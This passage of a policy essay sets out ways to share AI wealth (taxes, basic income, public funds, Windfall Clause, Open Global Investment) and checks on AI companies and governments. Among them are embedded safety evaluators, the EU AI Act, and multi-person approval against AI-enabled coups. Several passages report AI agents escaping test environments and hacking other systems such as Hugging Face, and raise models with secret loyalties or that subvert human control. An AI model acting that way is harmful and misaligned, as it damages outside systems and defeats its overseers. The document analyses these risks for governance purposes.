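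Competition between public and private computing limits what a government can do as well as what private suppliers can do. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research on rubbish collection in Minneapolis, where the city's own service became more efficient after private collectors began competing with it. Competition from private suppliers would also protect a researcher whose work offended the government, provided she could afford a private cloud. She would lose that alternative if the government took over all the large data centres.

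## Taxes, public ownership and guaranteed shares

A government could leave the chips, data centres and models with their owners but give everyone else a claim on the money these assets make. Such safeguards target premise 4 of the soft prison argument, that controllers decide how well other people live.

Taxes and basic income are the most familiar ways to share AI's benefits. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns. Under a Windfall Clause, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Universal basic compute would give people computing capacity instead of money. Open Global Investment is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's plan to let people worldwide buy shares in the companies building AGI.

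| Safeguard | Who pays | Who receives | Who can stop it | Across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI profits or compute | AI companies, and often their customers | The government that collects it | The legislature | Companies can move profits abroad |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Every citizen or resident | The legislature | Usually ends at the border |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Taxpayers, or shareholders who give up stock | Citizens, through dividends or public services | The legislature, within any constitutional limits | Can own foreign shares but usually pays only citizens |
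| Windfall Clause | Shareholders of companies that sign | Whoever the clause names | A company that finds a way out of the contract | Can pay people anywhere |
| Universal basic compute | Data centre owners or taxpayers | Everyone with an allowance | Whoever runs the machines, and their government | The host country can shut foreigners out |
| Open Global Investment | Investors, who buy their shares | Shareholders | The host government, by seizing or heavily taxing the company | Open to foreigners with savings |

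### Taxing profits or compute

The United States taxes work much more heavily than capital. If income shifts from workers to owners, the government will therefore collect a shrinking share of the economy just as more people need support, as Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) points out. The company lists possible new taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but says it isn't ready to recommend any of them. OpenAI has gone further, proposing higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs.

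Who bears the cost of a tax depends on the kind of tax. In the earlier subscription example, a monopolist charges $60 to 40 subscribers and makes a profit of $1,600 a month. A 22 per cent tax on that profit raises about $350 and leaves the price at $60, because the price that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A compute tax of $10 per subscriber also raises $350, but the company increases its price to $65 and keeps only 35 subscribers. The company loses $375 and users lose about $190, a total of about $565 for a tax that raises $350.

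If many companies competed, the price would rise from $20 to $30 and customers would pay the whole compute tax. But if the companies had equipment for only 40 customers, the price would stay at $60 and the owners would pay the tax. A compute tax would therefore fall mainly on owners while chips are scarce and on customers once chips are plentiful. It would also give companies less reason to add the capacity needed to end the shortage.

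A profit tax raises nothing from a company without profits, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Suppliers further up the chain make much of the profit. The United States can tax Nvidia, but South Korea has the first right to tax most of SK hynix's earnings. Companies can also shift profits to countries with low taxes. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent in 2021, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from the tax's main rules. Portugal could tax the Lisbon hospital's use of AI without anyone else's consent, though the hospital might end up paying.

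### Basic income and its critics

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, governments could finance a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. In Anthropic's framework, this idea applies only if unemployment rises above any historical peak.

Paying each of about 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's entire revenue, at its third-quarter pace, would provide about $250 per adult per year. Today a basic income would have to come mostly from taxes on the rest of the economy. Amodei expects AI to make the economy grow fast enough to change that.

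In *Beyond Redistribution*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, the legal scholar Ava Liu objects that basic income leaves decisions about technology with its owners. She argues that such schemes treat job losses as an unavoidable result of progress, even though company leaders choose what to automate. Shops, for example, installed self-checkout tills to cut labour costs by making customers do the work. Liu warns that companies might automate more aggressively if they knew the state would support the people they laid off. She wants stronger unions, employee ownership and bargaining across whole industries, so that workers can influence the technology itself.

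Liu accepts that a basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but argues against relying on it alone. Her own remedies would have to come early, because a union can influence what a company automates only while the company still needs the union's members.

*Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, presents government as the greater concern. It argues that markets spread wealth by making things cheaper, whereas politics spreads benefits "through dependency and discretion". It also argues that a basic income would turn private achievement into political patronage and be very hard to reverse.

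AI prices have fallen sharply, but low prices don't help someone with no income. The institute's point about discretion is stronger against conditional payments than against equal payments to everyone, which leave officials little to decide except the amount. If a basic income really were hard to reverse, people living on it would have less to fear.

### What a 10 per cent stake would pay

A public fund could give people a share of AI companies' growth without waiting for taxable profits. If it owns a fraction s of companies worth V, pays out a fraction p of its value each year and divides the money among N people, each person receives

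dividend = s × V × p / N

Norway's fund never holds more than 10 per cent of a listed company, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes. Suppose an American fund held exactly that much of three leading AI companies and paid out 4 per cent a year:

| Company | Value ($bn) | Value of a 10% stake ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | 1,950 | 195 |
| Anthropic | 1,750 | 175 |
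| OpenAI | 1,250 | 125 |
| Total | 4,950 | 495 |

The fund would pay out $19.8 billion a year, or about $73 to each of 270 million adults.

The values for SpaceX and Anthropic come from Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026), which covered Anthropic's first day of trading on 19 November. OpenAI has no market price, so its figure is the latest target for its private valuation, from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The example counts all of SpaceX, including its rockets and satellites, and assumes the fund gets its shares free and has no running costs. Anthropic's value includes stock options and other shares it has yet to issue. Excluding them lowers its value at the offering price from $1.5 trillion to $1.1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*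 (2026). The dividend would then fall to about $66.

Broadening the definition of "leading AI companies" to include Microsoft and Nvidia, valued at $3.8 trillion and $3.6 trillion, would raise the dividend somewhat, to about $183.

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state built from oil revenue, paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025 and holds more than $89 billion, according to the bill summary *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Its holdings equal roughly $120,000 per resident, compared with $1,800 per adult in the example. The three AI companies would have to be worth $67.5 trillion, nearly 14 times their current value, to support a $1,000 dividend on the same terms.

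The fund would also need cash to pay people. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 4 per cent of its shares each year, which would halve its stake in 17 years. The payments could still grow if share prices rose faster than 4 per cent a year, but a crash would cut the payments. Alaska's and Norway's funds reduce that risk by investing in thousands of companies in many industries.

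### Sanders, Trump and Altman

Senator Bernie Sanders would take much more than 10 per cent. In June 2026 he introduced a bill that would require companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Even half the stock of the largest AI companies would therefore provide only about as much per person as Alaska's fund does. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell, but the public's dividend would fall too.

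The bill would also give the public some control. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would use the fund's votes to block decisions they thought harmful. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI operations.

Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In July, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reported that most Americans favoured the stock transfer. But TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance in Congress, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. The new Democratic majorities could reintroduce it, but President Trump could veto it.

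Trump prefers voluntary stakes. He has talked about making the public "a partner with the companies", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that such stakes would give the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. Senator Angus King sees a "built-in conflict of interest" when a government regulates a company it partly owns, and Senator Tim Kaine worries about favouritism in government contracts (both quoted by Chalfant in *Debatable*, 2026).

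The conflict is more serious for a government than for its citizens. In the subscription example, replacing the monopolist with competing companies would cost owners $1,600 and benefit users by $2,400. If the users also owned 10 per cent of the monopolist through a public fund, they would lose $160 as owners but still be $2,240 better off overall. A finance minister who relied on that $160, however, might oppose the change.

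OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026 that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory", and the proposal leaves open where the money would come from. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has separately suggested that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, according to Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If companies issued new shares for this and the fund kept them all, after n years it would own

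1 − 1/1.025ⁿ

of each company. It would pass 10 per cent in the fifth year and reach half after about 28 years. Altman's plan would thus eventually take as much as Sanders's, but investors would have decades to adjust.

OpenAI might also donate shares to the government to start the fund, according to the American Action Forum. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation. Their motive matters less if the transfer is permanent and comes with no promise of lighter rules.

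Countries without leading AI developers have less to claim. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, likes Sanders's idea and has told two ministries to study a Malaysian fund, but the government has not explained who would pay for it (Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026)). Malaysia can't take half of OpenAI's shares, but it can bargain with companies that want to build there, as it did with Google, which agreed to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply as part of a $15 billion investment.

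### Promises made in advance

Researchers at Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020, under which a company would promise to share any extreme profits. The company would sign while such profits still seemed unlikely, so the promise would cost little at the time. If it saw a 1 per cent chance of one day owing $100 billion, the expected cost of signing would be $1 billion.

If the clause applied only to annual profits above 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, Nvidia would owe nothing, since its operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year. The clause is insurance against a future in which one company earns more than any company ever has, and it would do little about ordinary inequality before then.

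The great advantage of such a contract is that the money could go to people in any country, whereas governments spend most taxes at home. But no company has to sign, and one that did might develop its best AI in a separate company that the contract didn't cover, or refuse to pay and wait for a lawsuit. The promise would be worth most if the company became enormously powerful, which is also when a court would find it hardest to enforce.

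Anthropic announced a related plan in October 2026. Its Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $88 billion at the first day's closing price. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by 50 per cent, according to Portfolio.hu's *Eljött a pillanat, amikor az AI-laboroknak is fizetniük kell a gazdasági sokkokért?* (2026). If each rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, bringing the total to 15 per cent. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares could already go to public purposes.

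Unlike the Windfall Clause, the fund doesn't depend on extreme profits. But the board decides whether to make the later additions. Anthropic had not yet set rules for running the fund or paying out money when it announced the plan, and the public has no right to a payment until those rules provide for one.

### A share of compute

In 2024 Altman suggested that everyone might receive a share of a future model's compute, which they could use, sell or give away. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also treats access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity, in its 2026 proposals.

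A legal right to AI could serve a similar purpose. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that people deserve access because AI models learn from knowledge the public produced. They note that the EU's AI Act contains no such right. They also expect shortages of energy and network capacity to lead to rationing. In their thought experiment, 1.47 billion phone users each make 60 requests a second, or more than 5 trillion a minute in total. Everyone is unlikely to use AI that heavily at once, but a right to AI would still have to specify how much each person gets.

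The allowance would be modest at present. If all of Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure were divided equally among American adults, each would get about $12 worth a month. An allowance set as a fixed number of processor-hours would lose market value as better chips arrived. A fixed percentage of total capacity would hold its value better, because it would grow as companies built more.

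A compute allowance helps people who can't otherwise afford AI, but cash gives them more choice of supplier. An allowance for one company's model is useful only while the company provides that model. An allowance for Fable 5, for example, would have been worthless during the model's 19-day shutdown in June 2026. If people could sell their compute, they would in effect receive an income that rose and fell with its price.

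### Shares for the whole world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argues that property law may be sturdier than any new institution designed for AI. It proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments everywhere. A single country might be able to own up to 20 per cent. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to seize the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could also put data centres in several countries, so that no one government could seize them all.

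Bostrom expects wide ownership to help deter a government from breaking its promise, because many powerful people would lose money if it did. Wide ownership would also give rival countries a stake in the company's success and perhaps make them a little less eager to race against the company.

Bostrom compares this plan with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to almost 1, when one person owns everything. If a fraction f of the world's people own everything equally and the rest own nothing, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score 0.96. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

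Both scores indicate extreme inequality. They differ only slightly, but the two plans would benefit different people. A poor American would do better under nationalisation, while a rich German would do better under Bostrom's plan. A poor Kenyan would get almost nothing directly from either. Bostrom replies that charities and governments could buy shares for people who can't afford them, that governments could tax dividends, and that realistic alternatives would give poor countries even less influence.

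Shares may also give their holders very little control. Anthropic's seven founders together direct a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote and special shares carry 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the company in special shares and the public held the rest in ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

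### Whether ownership is harder to revoke

People who rely on a payment that someone else can withdraw are still dominated, however generous the payment is, so they remain in the soft prison. Supporters of public ownership reply that taking an asset from its legal owner is much harder than withdrawing a benefit.

Alaska's experience only partly supports that reply. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, so legislators can't simply spend it, but it doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the next year the state's highest court ruled that he had the power to do so. The public still owned the fund, but individual Alaskans had no enforceable right to the larger payment.

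Shares in a person's own name are safer than government benefits. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, but it did not stop Congress from ending Ephram Nestor's old-age benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put any AI shares the government receives into "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, according to TAG24. These accounts can now hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic would also allow shares in AI companies and offer such accounts to all working-age adults. The company wants to start before unemployment rises, because savings need time to grow. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 in 10 years and $15,000 in 40.

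Owners can also lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. In 1971 the US Congress gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village corporations that own land and businesses, and holders can't sell these shares unless the corporation's shareholders vote to allow it. This keeps ownership spread out, but a family that urgently needs money can't raise it by selling.

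Governments can also take property. In 1933 the United States made people hand over most of their gold at a fixed price, then raised the official price by 69 per cent. Foreign owners are more exposed. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They had a strong reason, but the freeze showed that a country's claim on assets abroad depends on its relations with the governments that host them. A Kenyan fund with shares in an American AI company would face the same risk.

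Strong property rights also protect whatever distribution of ownership exists when they take effect. American share ownership is already very unequal, and Bostrom's plan promises not to impose punitive taxes, which would probably rule out Sanders's 50 per cent stock tax. Spreading ownership before making it hard to revoke would give most people a secure income from AI, while doing so afterwards would mean the law mainly protected the people who already own the companies.

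## Checks on the companies and governments in control

A person can own shares in an AI company and still have no say in whom it serves. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body that can overrule their managers, and both now give outside evaluators access. Governments can restrain the companies further, but governments need checks on their power too.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

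OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation still controls the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept only about 26 per cent of the shares but kept the right to appoint and remove every director. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit on matters of safety and security. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model.

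The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the time of the reorganisation, all but one also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The agreements gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked the committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever stopped a release. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

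OpenAI's nonprofit board overruled management once, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not run the company without its staff. If AI takes over much of the staff's work, a threat to leave will have less effect. That could help a board remove a chief executive, but it could also help a chief executive ignore employees' objections.

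Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. A special class of stock lets the Trust elect some of Anthropic's directors, and in April 2026 the directors it had elected became a majority of the board. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company.

Shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. If the founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters counts towards that supermajority, nobody could reach it without them, and they would already hold more than half the votes needed. The Trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or reversed a management decision. The trustees may have objected in private, but outsiders have no evidence of how the Trust would fare in a dispute like OpenAI's.

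Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which could justify cheaper or wider access. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. As a customer, the Lisbon hospital can't bring such a suit, and it can't vote for trustees or Foundation directors.

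### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each promised to give outside safety evaluators access similar to an employee's. Two months earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Two staff members from the nonprofit METR and another researcher investigated, but they had only six days on site. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

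Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions to their findings but can't veto them, and METR can object to the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

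According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that bank examiners work for a state that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish what it finds.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its terms are tighter than Anthropic's terms for METR:

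| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged documents or model architecture | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Four months; OpenAI approves which employees it can talk to | Redactions; employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
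| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and documents | Redactions; nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

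Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. A delay is reasonable when publishing a flaw would help attackers, but it could also keep damaging findings from the public until after a model's launch.

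Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a useful safeguard against excessive redaction. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, so its members will have information that management hasn't filtered. Unlike Transluce, the committee can stop a release.

### What a company can hide without a veto

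METR had already tested how redaction works in practice when it reviewed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR could still publish its main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. It thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

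Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. He also said this review was separate from the new embedded programme, whose redactions may be lighter.

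The companies still choose who inspects them. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. The evaluator METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, though it says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

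A law could remove some of this discretion, and Anthropic (2026) wants governments to require leading developers to use outside evaluators and disclose the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies make few safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She worries about a system in which the public has to trust judgements it can't examine, and the redacted METR review is already close to that.

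### Safety but not distribution

All these assessments are about safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says their purpose is to share evidence and conclusions about the risks of building its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests that evaluators could tell the public about "benefits and risks", but the work it lists is testing models and their safeguards. Neither company has announced an assessment of how it divides compute among customers, why it refuses some of them, or whether some users get better answers than others.

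An evaluator looking for dangerous models could easily miss one that treats some customers unfairly. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model that secretly favoured its developer's political allies would be doing what its developer intended. Without customer data, METR couldn't tell who had received worse service, even if it noticed a suspicious instruction in Anthropic's systems.

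Evaluators could check some of this without reading anyone's private conversations. They could compare a company's records of who got scarce compute with its published policy. They could also send the same questions from invented users with different politics, as Timoneda did from outside the company. If the answers differed, evaluators could then look inside the company for the cause.

### The European Commission and the Paris Call

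Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents, appoint experts to test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or make the developer withdraw it.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million, which is less than the company now takes in each day. If it kept up its third-quarter pace for a full year, the limit would be about $2 billion. The limit therefore lags behind revenue when a company is growing this fast, and the threat of losing the European market probably matters more.

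Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, so the first big case may depend on whether the Commission has any authority over what developers do before a release.

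The Act covers risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which might allow the Commission to investigate a model that treated some groups unfairly. But the Act doesn't let the Commission set prices or make a developer serve anyone. A developer that dislikes the rules can stop selling in Europe, and the Lisbon hospital would lose the model anyway.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Without deadlines, it is hard to show that anyone has broken a promise. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

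If one developer's agents escape from a test, a shared alert could still let other developers check for the same weakness before their own agents escape. But the Call does not help a customer whom a developer refuses to serve.

### Courts and legislatures

The US Commerce Department did not need a judge's permission or a vote in Congress to issue the order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The 2018 export-control law exempts such orders from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but judges often defer to the government on national security. The hospital would have had an even weaker case, because foreigners abroad have few constitutional rights in American courts.

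Judges have sometimes ruled quickly against a president. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled less than two months later that he had no authority to do so. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Defense Department's "supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its views. But the next month an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

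Even two months would have been too slow to help Fable 5's users, who got the model back after 19 days. A legislature could protect them better by setting rules in advance. For example, it could let officials block a model for 14 days in an emergency and make the block lapse unless a court extended it.

The strength of a check depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. Under American law, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it early only by passing a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. Opponents of an emergency therefore need a two-thirds majority in both houses to stop it over the president's objection. If emergency orders lapsed automatically, officials would have to persuade someone else to continue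 them.

### Requiring more than one person's consent

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were slow to use force. Legislators got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and within three hours all 190 present had voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

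AI soldiers might carry out a coup that human soldiers would hesitate to join. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, proposes ways to stop a head of state or company executive from seizing power with AI's help. It recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts test models for secret loyalties. It also recommends giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, so that no individual or small group has exclusive use of them.

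A related safeguard is to require several people to approve the most consequential uses of AI. Suppose each of three officials would approve an abusive order 20 per cent of the time and a legitimate one 95 per cent of the time, and that they decide independently. The result depends on how many must agree:

| Rule | Abusive orders that pass | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides alone | 20% | 5% |
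| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Requiring approval from two of the three officials stops more abuse than relying on one official, and it blocks fewer legitimate orders. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly all abuse but also blocks one legitimate order in seven, which could be dangerous during a cyberattack. A government might therefore require all three approvals to turn AI on its own citizens but only two to defend a power grid.

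These figures depend on the officials deciding independently. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the president has secured the loyalty of all three, abusive orders pass nearly 11 per cent of the time even when all three must approve. Adding a fourth loyal official would achieve nothing. Having the legislature or a court appoint one of the three would help much more.

The stage at which the extra people have a say also matters. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from its silo, but the president alone can order the launch. The officers are meant to prevent an unauthorised launch, but they must carry out a valid order. Similarly, if two engineers had to enter passwords before an AI system would run, they would be no check on an executive who could dismiss them both.

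Training AI to refuse unlawful orders could restore some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide. But the developer would decide what the model treated as unlawful, and could retrain it later. Outsiders would have to test the model the army actually used, and test it again after every update.

### When the regulator becomes a controller

An agency with the power to withdraw a dangerous model from use can also withdraw a harmless one. If it can decide who receives scarce compute, companies and researchers will have reason to please it. The agency then fits the definition of a controller, and people who feared depending on OpenAI may instead depend on officials they can't remove.

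James Madison described a similar problem in 1788, while defending the proposed US Constitution. A government has to be able to control the people it governs, but something must also make it control itself. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and proposed dividing power among offices whose holders would have the means and the motive to resist one another.

Authorities can check one another in a circle, which avoids an endless search for a stronger guardian. The European Commission can fine OpenAI, and the EU's courts can cancel the fine. Elected governments appoint the judges, and voters can replace those governments. Each can block something different, so none has to be stronger than all the others.

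When several authorities oversee the same company, one can also act when another is unwilling. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. California and Delaware had also used their authority over nonprofits in 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control after talks with both states.

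But adding authorities can make access less secure if each can cut people off. Suppose four bodies can each block a model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that users lose the model that year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If at least two of the four had to agree, the chance would be about 1.4 per cent. It therefore makes sense to let any one authority investigate a controller and publish what it finds, but to require at least two to agree before people lose access for long.

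Authorities that look separate can also come under the same control. After 2010, Hungary's ruling party used its two-thirds majority in parliament to rewrite the constitution, enlarge the Constitutional Court and fill the new seats. Elections still worked after the other checks had failed, but voters took 16 years to remove the party, in April 2026. Throughout that time, the state still needed Hungarians to work, pay taxes and serve as police.

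Courts depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI agents replaced those officials, the courts would depend on whoever could instruct the agents or switch them off. Separation of powers would then have to extend to AI infrastructure. If the courts, the legislature and the armed forces used models from different developers, on machines that the others could not shut down, nobody could disable all three with one order. That would be expensive. The machines might also all contain chips from TSMC, but a halt in chip supplies would take effect slowly enough for the other institutions to respond.
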